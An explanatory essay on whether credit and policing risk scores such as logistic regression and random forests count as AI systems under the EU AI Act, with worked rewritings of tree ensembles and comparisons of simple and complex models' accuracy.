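A lender in the EU may soon need to know whether its scorecard legally counts as an AI system. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies its strictest general requirements to "high-risk" uses of AI, which include assessing a person's creditworthiness, eligibility for public benefits, or, for suspects, likelihood of reoffending. The Act exempts systems that do only minor or preparatory tasks, but DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that this exemption never covers profiling. Since a credit score is a profile of a person, the main way for a lender to keep its ordinary consumer scorecard out of the high-risk category is to show that it isn't an AI system.

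The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, among other things, "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions. Recital 12, an explanatory passage in the Act, says this capability includes deriving models or algorithms from data, and that the definition excludes systems that run on rules defined solely by people. On a plain reading, a logistic regression would count as an AI system because a program derives its weights from data, while a score whose points were set by a committee would not.

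According to Poretschkin, the first draft of the AI Act listed methods that included general statistical procedures, and critics objected that the list would cover a lot of conventional software. A compromise draft from the Council of the EU removed the list and mentioned logistic regression in a recital as an example of machine learning. The final definition is technology-neutral, so it neither includes nor excludes regression by name.

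The European Commission then had to write guidelines on the definition. In February, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system* that a dispute between Commission departments over whether the Act should cover logistic regression had delayed the guidelines. The Commission published a text that month and issued the formal version, *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), in July.

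### Paragraph 42

Lenders rely on paragraph 42, which excludes from the definition any system "used to improve mathematical optimisation" or to speed up and approximate established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". This may exclude regression models themselves, or only software that makes optimisation faster, with regression as an example of the kind of calculation it speeds up.

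The examples that follow fit the second meaning better. In one, machine learning replaces slow calculations of cloud physics inside a weather model, and in another, it helps a satellite network allocate bandwidth. Neither involves a forecast about a person. In paragraph 45, the Commission adds that such systems adjust themselves to compute more efficiently, rather than to change their "decision making models in an intelligent way".

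The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) relies on that contrast in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). Fitting a logistic regression to decide who is eligible for benefits adjusts a decision-making model, so ICCL concludes that the Act covers it. The passage as a whole supports this reading of paragraph 42 better than the lenders'. The lenders can reply that the Commission, after a dispute about logistic regression, would hardly have mentioned the technique if it had meant to exclude only weather and satellite software.

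The Commission's reasons do not settle the matter. It writes that these models have the capacity to infer but "do not transcend 'basic data processing'". According to recital 12, however, the capacity to infer does go beyond basic data processing. ICCL and Poretschkin point out this contradiction. The Commission also describes basic data processing in paragraph 46 as involving no learning or modelling at any stage, which cannot be true of a regression fitted to past loans.

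The Commission suggests treating long and established use as an indication that a system does only basic processing. ICCL objects that the age of a technique should be irrelevant. Age would also be a poor way to separate regression from trees, since Breiman, Friedman and two colleagues published their book on classification and regression trees in 1984.

### Paragraphs 49 to 51

A separate exclusion covers "simple prediction systems". Under paragraph 49, a system falls outside the definition if a basic statistical learning rule can match its performance, even if the system technically uses machine learning. Paragraphs 50 and 51 give examples: forecasting a share price as its historical average, tomorrow's temperature as last week's average, or the time to resolve a customer's complaint as the average of past cases.

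If "basic rule" means an average of that sort, the exclusion is narrow. The equivalent rule for HART would label every suspect moderate risk, and HART did about 14 points better than that in 2013. A European tool with the same record would therefore not be excluded under paragraph 49. The two scorecards would not be excluded either, because they rank borrowers, which a forecast that gives every borrower the same risk cannot do.

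The phrase could also cover logistic regression, but that would have odd results. Poretschkin's manual card performs nearly as well as the semi-automated one, so both might fall outside the Act, even though part of the semi-automated card was built using a tree. A random forest would count as an AI system only on records where it beat a regression. A police force would have to build a competing formula, which Durham never did, to find out whether its forest counted. ICCL cites paragraph 49 as another strange reason for an exclusion, and this reading would justify that criticism. The Commission's examples suggest that it intended only the narrow meaning.

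### The lenders' arguments

Lenders have campaigned to exclude regression since before the guidelines appeared. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Leaseurope, the federation of European leasing companies, takes some credit for moving the Commission towards a narrower definition. It describes logistic regression as deterministic, interpretable and unchanging once in use. But HART, a forest, was also deterministic and unchanging once in use, so those two properties do not distinguish regression from a forest. The Commission also states in paragraph 23 of its guidelines that a system can be AI without learning in use.

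The German Banking Industry Committee's *Key Considerations for the Implementation of the AI Act* (2026) makes a better argument, similar to Breiman's distinction as Poretschkin describes it. It says that people fully specify the structure of a stand-alone regression, and that anyone can read each input's effect from its weight. The committee accepts that a regression may belong to an AI system if other components materially shape its logic, for instance by selecting or generating inputs in ways that fixed rules do not fully determine. The semi-automated scorecard could therefore belong to an AI system, since nobody knew in advance which inputs its selection program would keep, although the program followed fixed instructions.

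AFME's *Stakeholder Consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), a submission from an association of large banks, likewise describes traditional models as relying on "manually selected variables". That description fits only the manual card. The Association of German Banks, in comments published by the Financial Stability Board, concedes that regression "can be described as machine learning" but does not want it classed as AI. This concession is awkward under the AI Act because recital 12 lists machine learning among the techniques that enable a system to infer.

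The European Central Bank (2026) supports the lenders on different grounds. In an opinion on amendments to the Act, it asked legislators to expressly exclude linear and logistic regression from high-risk AI when lenders use them for credit scoring. It argues that a limited and stable set of parameters fully explains these models, and that the Act's stricter rules are mainly for models that lack this transparency. Under the ECB's proposal, a regression within a more complex system would still be assessed together with the rest of that system.

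This argument concerns how hard a model is to explain, which has little to do with how much the data determined. It would justify excluding both scorecards, and perhaps a small decision tree. It also ignores the forecast's effect on people, since a short formula does not make a refusal less harmful. CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance* reports that the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe opposes the exclusion because regressions can seriously affect people's rights when institutions use them for credit, insurance prices or welfare.

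### Where the law stands

The credit-scoring part of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, sorts systems by their intended purpose and does not mention regression. One example of a high-risk system scores a person's creditworthiness from income and payment behaviour to support a decision on consumer credit or a mortgage. Both of Poretschkin's scorecards could do that, but the example begins with "An AI system", so it applies only to a model that already meets the definition of an AI system.

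In April 2026 the German committee wrote of signs that the EU's AI Office might be extending its interpretation to common statistical methods, and of difficulties among some national supervisors. Neither the AI Office nor a national supervisor seems to have said so publicly. The EU adopted amendments to the Act in June, but the uncertainty evidently remained. In July AFME was still asking for static logistic regression to be excluded from the definition, warning that member states might otherwise interpret the definition differently. DLA Piper reports that financial firms still find it hard to apply.

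On Poretschkin's analysis, a system at Level 3 or above has the capability to infer, so the semi-automated scorecard and any random forest would meet that part of the definition. Whether the manual card does depends on the disputed reading of paragraph 42, and a regression with automatic selection of inputs falls between these two cases. A lender could change its card's status by replacing the program's cuts with its own, even if applicants' scores hardly changed.

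The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation. The high-risk rules will apply to stand-alone systems such as credit scores from 2 December 2027 (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026).

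## What the finished ensemble computes

After training, a model is a fixed function that turns each set of input values into a forecast. Two models that give the same forecast for every possible set of inputs compute the same function, even if one is a page of yes/no tests and the other a line of arithmetic. If a forest computes something of a different kind from a formula, rewriting the forest in another notation should not remove the difference. A forest can be rewritten exactly as a single large tree, as a sum of effects, or as a weighted average of past cases.

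### One large tree

Of the three invented trees that voted on the 22-year-old, tree A forecasts rearrest for people under 25 with two or more prior arrests. Tree B forecasts it for anyone who is under 21 or has five or more prior arrests, and tree C for anyone who is under 19 or has three or more.

The three trees can be merged by replacing every leaf of tree A with a copy of tree B, then every leaf of the result with a copy of tree C. Each tree has three leaves, so the merged tree has 27. Everyone who reaches a given leaf has received the same three votes, so the leaf can carry the majority forecast. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) uses this construction to show that there is always a single equivalent tree no deeper than the sum of the original trees' depths.

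Most of the 27 leaves are unnecessary. Some can't be reached because they require the same person to have fewer than two arrests in tree A and five or more in tree B. To find the smallest equivalent tree, Vidal and colleagues first collect every cut the ensemble makes on each input. The three trees cut age at 19, 21 and 25 and arrests at 2, 3 and 5, which gives a grid of 16 cells, and the votes are the same everywhere within a cell.

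| Age | 0–1 arrests | 2 arrests | 3–4 arrests | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 19 | Rearrest | Rearrest | Rearrest | Rearrest |
| 19–20 | No rearrest | Rearrest | Rearrest | Rearrest |
| 21–24 | No rearrest | No rearrest | Rearrest | Rearrest |
| 25 or over | No rearrest | No rearrest | No rearrest | Rearrest |

A rectangular block of cells that all have the same forecast needs no tests. For any other block, the program tries every cut and keeps the best one:

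tests(block) = smallest value, over all cuts, of 1 + tests(one side) + tests(other side)

It stores each answer so it solves each block only once. This grid contains 100 blocks, and the smallest tree for the whole grid has six tests and seven leaves.

The grid also shows that the majority vote is equivalent to a points score that fits on a card, which is hard to see in the trees. A person gets 3 points if under 19, 2 points if aged 19 to 20, 1 point if aged 21 to 24 and none if older. Two arrests add 1 point, three or four add 2 points, and five or more add 3 points. The vote forecasts rearrest exactly when the total is at least 3. The 22-year-old scores 1 + 2 = 3. The vote is equivalent to this score even though Tree A contains an interaction, but three other trees might not have combined into a points score.

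Vidal and colleagues tried their method on six data sets, with forests of ten trees that were each at most three tests deep. They trained each forest ten times on different parts of the data. The table gives average numbers of leaves.

| Data | Forest, all ten trees | Smallest equivalent tree | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61.1 | 890.1 | 23.1 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 46.7 | 37.1 | 11.4 |
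| FICO (credit) | 47.3 | 39.2 | 12.0 |
| HTRU2 (pulsars) | 42.6 | 11.9 | 6.4 |
| Diabetes | 53.7 | 169.7 | 30.7 |
| Wheat seeds | 55.7 | 214.6 | 14.2 |

On three of the six datasets, including the reoffending and credit records, the single tree was on average smaller than the forest it replaced. On the breast cancer records it was almost 15 times as large. Sizes also varied widely within a dataset. The ten credit forests had between 40 and 52 leaves each, but their smallest equivalent trees had between 4 and 107. An inspector counting only the forests' leaves would have judged them about equally complicated.

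The pruned trees no longer match the ensemble exactly. Vidal and colleagues removed every test that had no training records on one side, because many such tests only separate combinations that never occur, such as being male and pregnant. But a rare new case could still fall in a region that the pruning changed.

An older approach aims only to approximate the ensemble. Breiman and Shang, who introduced "born-again" trees in 1996, used an ensemble to label artificial cases and then fitted one tree to them. Even that tree can grow too large to interpret, according to *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023).

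None of this produces a readable version of HART. Merging its 509 trees leaf by leaf, at roughly 8,250 tests per tree, would give a tree whose number of leaves has about 2,000 digits. Nearly all of those leaves would be unreachable, but finding the smallest tree would also be hopeless. If the forest cut each of its 34 inputs in only two places, the grid would have 3³⁴ cells, or about 17 quadrillion. The search is also hard in the formal sense. Finding the smallest tree for each breast cancer forest took 23 minutes on average, even though those forests had only nine inputs.

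### A vote on 21 questions

The size of the single tree can be badly misleading. For example, suppose a form has 21 yes/no questions, and a forest has one tree for each question. Each tree has a single test, and a "yes" is a vote for high risk. The forest forecasts high risk if at least 11 trees vote for it. *On the Trade-off between the Number of Nodes and the Number of Trees* (Akutsu, Melkman and Takasu, 2023) uses this majority rule to study how many trees a forest needs.

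To count the leaves of the smallest equivalent tree, let L(a, b) be the number needed when *a* more yeses would settle the matter one way and *b* more noes would settle it the other way. If either number is zero, the result is known and one leaf is enough. Otherwise the tree has to test another question. It doesn't matter which, because they all count equally, so

L(a, b) = L(a − 1, b) + L(a, b − 1)

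This is the rule that generates Pascal's triangle, and its solution is (a + b)! / (a! b!). With three questions, two yeses or two noes decide the vote, so the smallest tree has L(2, 2) = 6 leaves. With five questions it has 20 leaves, and with 21 it has 705,432. A form with 25 questions would need about 10.4 million leaves, more than twice the number of decision points in HART.

Dahiya and Mahajan (2022) note in *On (Simple) Decision Tree Rank* that if a rule depends only on how many answers are yes, any tree for it must have at least one path that tests every input, whatever the order of the tests. An official would still describe the rule briefly, as "one point per yes, high risk at 11 points".

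| How the 21-question rule is written | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Points score | 21 equal weights and a threshold |
| Forest | 21 trees with one test each |
| Decision graph | 121 tests |
| Smallest single tree | 705,431 tests |

A decision graph is a tree whose branches may rejoin. Someone who answers yes then no can continue from the same test as someone who answers no then yes. A tree would need two copies of that test and everything that follows it.

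Akutsu and colleagues also consider forests between these extremes. They cite an earlier result that a forest of T trees needs a number of nodes that grows at least as fast as

(2ⁿ / √n)^(2/(T + 1))

to compute the majority of n inputs. With one tree the exponent is 1, so the size almost doubles with each new question. With three trees the exponent is ½, and with five it is ⅓. They also prove that a forest with two trees fewer than the number of questions can manage with trees whose size grows only as n². A vote is therefore a very compact way to write some rules, and a single tree a very wasteful one.

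Real forests show the same mismatch between their size and the complexity of the function they compute. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (Ji and Darwiche, 2026) describes a program that converts a forest into decision graphs. One forest, trained on artificial data with ten yes/no inputs, had 100 trees and 2,904 nodes, but its graphs averaged 22 nodes per class, few enough to fit on a page. Another, trained on radar measurements with 34 inputs, had only 16 trees and 270 nodes, but its graphs averaged about 582,000 nodes per class. The program does not guarantee the smallest possible graphs, so the second figure may be higher than necessary.

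Oswald and colleagues' figure of 4.2 million decision points is a count of this sort. It describes how Durham's software stored the model, and a far simpler rule could have produced a larger number. HART may still be more complicated than a points score, since the radar forest shows that a modest collection of trees can compute something that stays long in other notations. Finding out how complicated HART's function is would require looking for a shorter way to write it, and the count doesn't show whether one exists.

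### A sum of effects

A points score is easy to read because it adds up a separate contribution from each input. An ensemble can also be written as a sum, but its contributions may each depend on several inputs at once.

Each leaf of a tree contributes its value only if a case passes all the tests on the way there. Tree A's forecast of rearrest, for instance, is 1 if both "two or more arrests" and "under 25" are true, which is the product of two yes/no conditions. A leaf at the end of *d* tests gives a product of *d* conditions, involving at most *d* different inputs. Adding up all the leaves of all the trees, and grouping them by the inputs they use, gives

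F(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼₖ(xᵢ, xⱼ, xₖ) + …

Here f₀ is a constant, each fᵢ is the effect of one input alone, each fᵢⱼ is an interaction between two, and so on. In a boosted model, F is the total in log-odds. If its trees are at most *d* tests deep, no term involves more than *d* inputs.

With *d* = 1, only the separate effects of each input remain. Suppose four one-test trees add 0.3 to the log-odds for being under 25, 0.2 for being under 21, 0.4 for two or more arrests and 0.3 for five or more. The two age trees merge into one scale that adds 0.5 under 21, 0.3 from 21 to 24, and nothing from 25. The arrest trees merge into another that adds nothing below two arrests, 0.4 from two to four, and 0.7 from five. A thousand more trees on these inputs would add steps to the two scales but no new scales. The result is a scorecard much like Poretschkin's semi-automated one, with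 ranges chosen from the data, and each input's effect fits on one chart.

Two-test trees add interactions between pairs of inputs, and a reader can still view each pair as a grid of shaded cells. Explainable boosting machines include only selected pairs and no larger groups. A model with HART's 34 inputs has 34 single effects, 561 possible pairs, 5,984 possible groups of three and 46,376 possible groups of four, though it need not use them all. The forum post's example has a hundred trees, each three tests deep. Each tree has four final tests, so it can involve at most four groups of three, and the whole model at most 400. But showing a group of three takes a stack of grids, and to follow one person's forecast a reader would have to find that person's place in every stack.

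Random forests have no such useful limit because their trees are deep. The share of trees voting for a class is a sum of the same form, but a path with 12 tests, like the one Barnes and Hyatt traced, can involve all 12 inputs to Philadelphia's model.

The terms in the sum also depend on the population used for averaging, which a chart can hide. In tree A, being under 25 changes the forecast from 0 to 1 for people with two or more arrests and changes nothing for everyone else. The average effect is 0.5 if the two groups count equally, but 0.1 if only one person in ten has two or more arrests. The tree is the same in both calculations, and the interaction term changes so that the sum still gives the same forecasts. Someone who publishes a chart of "the effect of age" in an ensemble with interactions therefore has to choose which population to average over.

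For yes/no inputs, Dahiya and Mahajan describe the version that counts every combination of answers equally. It makes the sum unique. Let sᵢ be −1 for a yes and +1 for a no. The majority vote on three questions, with 1 for high risk and 0 otherwise, is then

½ − ¼(s₁ + s₂ + s₃) + ¼ s₁s₂s₃

With three yeses this gives ½ + ¾ − ¼ = 1, and with one yes it gives ½ − ¼ − ¼ = 0. So even the simplest vote has a three-way interaction. The vote on 21 questions has a separate term for every group with an odd number of inputs, which is 1,048,576 terms besides the constant. Without the threshold of 11, the same rule is a sum with no interactions.

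Whether a model has interactions therefore depends on the scale used to measure its output. This is also true of the logistic regression in the first section, whose inputs add up in log-odds but not in probability, so a fair comparison has to use the same scale for both models. In log-odds, a boosted model made of one-test trees has no more interactions than the regression, and each extra level of depth allows interactions among one more input. The change is gradual, and describing the model by these groups of interacting inputs stops being much use to a reader at around three inputs per group.

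### A weighted average of past cases

The sum of effects describes a forecast through its inputs. The same forecast can also be described through the people in the training data. In a forest that averages its trees, each tree's output is the average outcome of the past cases in one leaf. The forest's forecast is therefore an average of past outcomes, with the weight of past case *i* given by

wᵢ(x) = (1/m) × Σ over trees of [1 / (number of cases in x's leaf) if case *i* is in that leaf, otherwise 0]

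where m is the number of trees. The weights add up to 1. If a tree's random sample contains a case twice, the case counts twice in that tree.

Suppose three trees with different tests place the 22-year-old with 3 prior arrests in leaves with the following past cases.

| Past case | Age | Prior arrests | Rearrested? | In the same leaf in | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 21 | 3 | Yes | Trees 1, 2 and 3 | 0.444 |
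| Q | 24 | 4 | Yes | Trees 1 and 3 | 0.278 |
| R | 22 | 1 | No | Tree 2 | 0.167 |
| S | 30 | 3 | No | Tree 3 | 0.111 |
| T | 45 | 0 | No | None | 0 |

P shares a leaf of two cases in trees 1 and 2 and a leaf of three in tree 3, so its weight is (½ + ½ + ⅓) / 3, or 0.444. The other person who was rearrested has a weight of 0.278, so the forecast is 0.444 + 0.278 = 0.722. Averaging the rearrest rates of the three leaves, which are 1, ½ and ⅔, gives the same figure.

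This makes a forest look a lot like k-nearest neighbours, which also forecasts from similar past cases. *Dual Interpretation of Machine Learning Forecasts* (Goulet Coulombe, Göbel and Klieber, 2025) cites Lin and Jeon (2006), among others, for this connection. The main difference is how the two methods measure similarity. In k-nearest neighbours, a person usually chooses the measure of distance. In a forest, two people are close if they end up in the same leaf in many trees, and the trees' tests depend on the outcomes in the training data. If age separates those outcomes better than home address does, the forest will separate people by age more often. Statisticians call this kind of method an adaptive smoother.

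Poretschkin puts trees and k-nearest neighbours at separate sublevels, but the weights show that a forest has both explicit rules and an implicit measure of similarity.

Linear regression also gives a weighted combination of past outcomes, although people rarely present it that way. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues start from the standard formula for its coefficients,

β̂ = (X′X + λI)⁻¹X′y

where X is the table of past inputs, y the list of past outcomes and λ a penalty that shrinks the coefficients (zero in ordinary regression). The forecast for a new case x is x′β̂, so the weights on the past outcomes are x′(X′X + λI)⁻¹X′. With one input and an intercept, and no penalty, they reduce to

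wᵢ(x) = 1/n + (x − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄) / Σ(xⱼ − x̄)²

When a line is fitted to five past cases aged 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, their weights in the forecast for a new person aged 20 are 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0 and −0.2. The weights add up to 1, like those of the forest, but the 60-year-old's is negative. If the 60-year-old had been rearrested, the line would tilt and the new person's forecast would be 0.2 lower.

The forest gives distant cases zero weight and never gives a case negative weight, so its averaged forecast can't fall outside the range of recorded outcomes, though a linear regression's can. The regression's weights depend only on the inputs of past cases, while the forest's also depend on their outcomes. The two methods therefore compute different things even when both are written as weighted sums of past outcomes. But boosted trees, which are also tree ensembles, can have negative weights as regression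 can, because each new tree corrects forecasts that already contain earlier outcomes.

The match is also less exact for some of the models in this debate. In a voting forest such as HART, each tree replaces the outcomes in a leaf with the most common one. A leaf where six of ten people were rearrested counts as a full vote for rearrest, so the vote share equals a weighted average of outcomes only if everyone in each leaf had the same outcome. Logistic regression doesn't match exactly either, because it passes a weighted sum of its inputs through a curve. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues need an additional model to recover weights for it.

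They wanted to make economic forecasts easier to discuss, so they listed the weight of each past quarter in forecasts of American inflation, growth and unemployment. An economist could then see which episodes a model was using as precedents. For the third quarter of 2020, all of their models forecast inflation below the actual 4.5%, and some went as low as −5%. The weights showed that the forecasts were low because the models relied heavily on late 2008, when oil prices had also collapsed, and because some treated early 2020 as the opposite of the inflationary late 1970s. Without those comparisons, the forecasts were much closer to the actual figure.

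For early 2021, boosted trees, a neural network and a penalised linear regression all drew on the calm years before the pandemic and forecast inflation slightly above 2%. Another model gave much more weight to 1974–1986. An economist in 2021 could not have determined from the weights which forecast was right, but economists could use them to debate which period of history was more relevant. The weights also made overconfidence easier to spot. A random forest put the probability of a recession at nearly 70% because it treated 2024 as similar to the financial crisis and to past periods of rapid interest rate rises. Several of the other models had relied on the same kind of precedent in 2022 and wrongly forecast a sharp contraction.

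This works because there are only a few hundred quarters, they come in order, and economists know what happened in them. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues write that the approach "leads nowhere" with large data sets that have no such order, and police records fit that description. HART's 104,000 custody events, spread over about 8,250 leaves per tree, average roughly 13 per leaf. Across 509 trees, one forecast could draw on more than 6,000 entries, many of them repeats. A suspect given this list would see strangers' arrests, each with a tiny weight, and learn little about why the trees had grouped him with those people.

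### Neural networks and the limits of rewriting

Neural networks can be rewritten in much the same way. In a common design, each unit adds up weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. A unit that computes "arrests minus 2" outputs zero for up to two arrests, then rises by one with each further arrest. Once we know which units are on (have a positive output) for a given case, the rest of the network is a linear formula. The network is therefore a tree that tests whether each unit is on, with a linear formula at every leaf. Those tests apply to weighted sums of inputs, which are harder to interpret than "under 25?", and *k* units can be on or off in up to 2ᵏ combinations. Vidal and colleagues say that a simple model typically can't replace a network exactly. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues nevertheless obtain weights on past cases for networks whose last layer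 is linear, by treating that layer as a regression on the outputs of the layer before it.

If even neural networks can be rewritten as trees, writing two models in the same notation shows less about their similarity than it seems to. Dahiya and Mahajan point out that every yes/no function of *n* yes/no inputs has a decision tree with at most 2ⁿ leaves and a unique sum with at most 2ⁿ terms. The description of a forest as "just a big tree" or "just a sum" therefore fits any such function, including one whose outputs were chosen by coin toss.

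The step-by-step comparison is better evidence of continuity. A scorecard with learned ranges is a boosted model of one-test trees. Deeper trees add combinations of two variables, then three, and the model computes in the same way at every depth. But a function in the same family as a points score may still have no version short enough for a person to read, and nobody seems to have looked for such a version of HART.

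## How much accuracy the added complexity buys, and how much a smaller model can keep

Police forces and lenders that give up a readable formula usually hope for better forecasts in return. Durham never tested HART against a formula. The Philadelphia homicide study that Urwin cited in support of machine learning did compare it with a formula, but not on equal terms.

### Large gains and small ones

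In *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025) predicted household income from the 2022 General Social Survey, an American survey for which they had 4,000 respondents and 15,000 variables. They measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation in income that a model accounts for on new records. A single tree with four leaves had an R² of 0.28, and 500 boosted trees had 0.55. This is a large gain, but over a very crude model, since a tree with four leaves can only give four different forecasts.

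In their hospital example, they predicted how long 21,023 patients would stay in intensive care, using 217 inputs from the first 24 hours. A lasso regression, which is a linear formula with a penalty that sets many of its weights to zero, had an R² of 0.19. A single tree had 0.21, and 1,000 boosted trees had 0.32. The ensemble was clearly better than the formula but still left about two-thirds of the variation unexplained.

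Older studies of sales and other time series differ on whether complexity improves accuracy. *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2018) found that traditional statistical methods beat popular machine-learning methods on 1,045 monthly series at every forecasting horizon. A commenter on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog objected that each series had only 81 to 126 observations, that the researchers had picked statistical methods that had already done well on the same data, and that some of the machine-learning software dated from 1995. Two years later, the same researchers ran the M5 competition on more than 40,000 related series of Walmart sales. Boosted trees won with an error more than 20% below that of the best standard benchmark, probably because a model trained on all the series together had far more data to learn from.

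Extra complexity has often helped much less in forecasts about people. In the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results Salganik and colleagues published in 2020, 160 teams used nearly 13,000 variables on about 4,200 American families to predict outcomes such as a child's school grades at age 15. The best entries were only slightly more accurate than a regression with four inputs. Dressel and Farid found in 2018 that a formula using only age and number of past convictions predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts, and that a more flexible model did no better. In a 2019 review of 71 medical studies, Christodoulou and colleagues found that machine learning performed no better on average than logistic regression in the comparisons at low risk of bias, though it did perform better in the poorly designed ones.

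These results don't conflict with the hospital example. A tree can improve on a formula only if the data contain nonlinear effects or interactions that the formula leaves out, and enough records to detect them. With two or three inputs whose effects are fairly steady, a tree can add little accuracy.

### The Philadelphia homicide forecasts

In *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees* (2009), Berk, Sherman and colleagues tried to identify which people on probation or parole in Philadelphia would be charged with homicide or attempted homicide within two years. Barnes, who later built HART, was a co-author. They randomly chose 30,000 of more than 66,000 cases for training and kept the rest for testing. Only 322 of the training cases (1.1%) led to such a charge.

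| Results on the 30,000 training cases | Charged, and flagged | Charged, but missed | False alarms | Cost if a miss counts 10 and a false alarm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1 | 321 | 1 | 3,211 |
| Random forest (out-of-bag) | 137 | 185 | 1,764 | 3,614 |
| Flagging nobody | 0 | 322 | 0 | 3,220 |

The regression missed 99.7% of the people who were charged, while the forest missed 57%. The forest did about as well on the test cases, where it identified 147 of the 345 people who were charged. Berk and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to curved relationships that the regression could not fit.

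Much of the contrast between the regression and the forest probably comes from the cut-off instead. The study doesn't report a cut-off for the regression, but the usual one of one half would explain why it flagged only two people in 30,000. To reach that cut-off, a person would need about 47 times the average risk of 1.1%. Only 7.2% of the people the forest flagged were charged, so their average risk was also far below one half. With a cut-off of one half, the forest too would have missed almost everyone who was charged.

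Unlike the regression, the forest was tuned to reflect probation officials' view that missing a future homicide was about ten times as bad as a false alarm. Its builders changed the mix of cases drawn for each tree until false alarms outnumbered misses by about ten to one. With a regression, the same weighting would mean flagging anyone whose predicted probability of homicide was above 1/11, or about 9%. Berk and colleagues do not report how the regression would have performed with that cut-off.

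They also treat the ratio between the numbers of two kinds of error as if it were the ratio between how bad those errors are. The last column of the table applies the officials' weighting directly, counting a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm. By that measure the forest did worse than the regression, and worse than flagging nobody. At ten to one, flagging a group is justified only if at least 1 in 11 of its members would be charged, and in the forest's group it was about 1 in 14. The forest becomes worth using if a miss is at least 13 times as bad as a false alarm, or 15 times on the test cases. Although the officials gave a figure of ten, they might well accept 13 or 15, since a false alarm mainly meant closer supervision and extra services for someone who was also likely to commit other serious crimes.

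The forest did find a high-risk group. Of the people it flagged in the test cases, 6.3% were charged, about six times the average rate, though Berk and colleagues describe an eightfold improvement. A fair test of the regression would take the 1,901 people it gave the highest probabilities, the same number as the forest flagged, and count how many were charged. That group might have been as risky as the forest's or much less risky.

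A simpler model might do worse than the forest. The forest's plots show that risk falls steeply between the ages of 18 and 30 and then stays flat. A regression with a single weight for age would wrongly keep lowering its risk estimate after 30. A modeller could fix this by adding a term that holds the effect of age constant after 30, but Berk and colleagues point out that nobody knew the shapes of these curves beforehand. The forest's curves come from the data, so the modeller doesn't have to guess their shapes. We don't know how much accuracy this added in Philadelphia.

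### The best models for tabular data in 2026

For years, boosted trees were the default choice for tabular data, which is data in rows and columns, such as police or bank records. Their main rivals are now pretrained tabular models. Developers train a neural network once on very many tables, and the user then gives it past cases with their outcomes and the new cases to forecast. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes how the best-known family, TabPFN, learned from millions of artificial data sets. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains that such a model does not update its weights for a new table, and cites work that likens it to nearest neighbours with a learned measure of distance.

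The main public comparison is TabArena, which tests models on 51 data sets. Its organisers chose them by hand to avoid faults such as duplicate records or inputs that leak the outcome, according to *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026). At its launch, *TabArena* (2025) reported that boosted trees were still competitive, that neural networks had caught up when given more computing time, and that pretrained models excelled on smaller data sets.

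The pretrained models have since moved further ahead. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report by that model's developers, says pretrained models have replaced boosted trees as the strongest predictors on standard small and medium-sized benchmarks. Independent figures support this. In TabArena's June 2026 ranking for 36 small data sets, shown in Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, the best boosted trees were 253 Elo points behind TabPFN-3. Under Elo, the rating system used in chess, that gap means TabPFN-3 should win about 81% of direct comparisons. *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* reports that the newest pretrained models win about 83% of the time on TabBench, a company's benchmark of 189 classification tasks.

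Win rates show how often one model is ahead, but not by how much. In lending the lead is small. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) compares TabPFN-3 with CatBoost, a leading boosted-tree program, by AUC, the share of defaulter and non-defaulter pairs that a model ranks correctly. Guesswork has an AUC of 0.5, and Poretschkin's two scorecards had about 0.85. TabPFN-3 had the higher AUC on 13 of 14 credit-default data sets, by 0.015 on average. CatBoost did better on Home Credit, which has 307,511 records, and TabPFN-3's advantage tended to be smaller on larger data sets.

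Results on medical records are more mixed. In the clinical comparison in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (October 2026), boosted trees outscore a pretrained model called TabICL on two sets of intensive-care records, by 0.819 to 0.800 on MIMIC and 0.792 to 0.771 on eICU. TabICL matches or slightly beats the trees on the other six data sets.

Few of these comparisons include a simple formula alongside the most accurate models. *Beyond IID* (2026) does so in a table for a data set called "kick". After tuning, a linear model and a random forest both had a test error of 0.249, while CatBoost had 0.231. An untuned TabPFN-2.6 had 0.228. The results varied by about 0.03 between test runs, so even the gap between the linear model and the best one is uncertain. This is only one data set, but on it a random forest, the type of model Durham used, did no better than the linear model,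 while boosted trees appeared to do slightly better.

A police force that wanted the most accurate model for a small or medium-sized data set would therefore often have to give up both trees and formulas for a neural network, which has no rules to print and is usually modestly more accurate. TabBench also uses data sets in which the new cases resemble the old ones, which makes every model look more accurate than it would be if the cases changed. HART's accuracy fell by nearly six points between its construction data and the following year's suspects.

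### Why many models are about equally accurate

Two models can use different inputs and still be right about equally often. Statisticians call the set of models that are nearly as accurate as the best one a Rashomon set. In 2022 Semenova, Rudin and Parr argued that a large Rashomon set is likely to contain a simple model. Semenova and Rudin later argued that noisy outcomes, which the inputs only partly determine, lead to large Rashomon sets.

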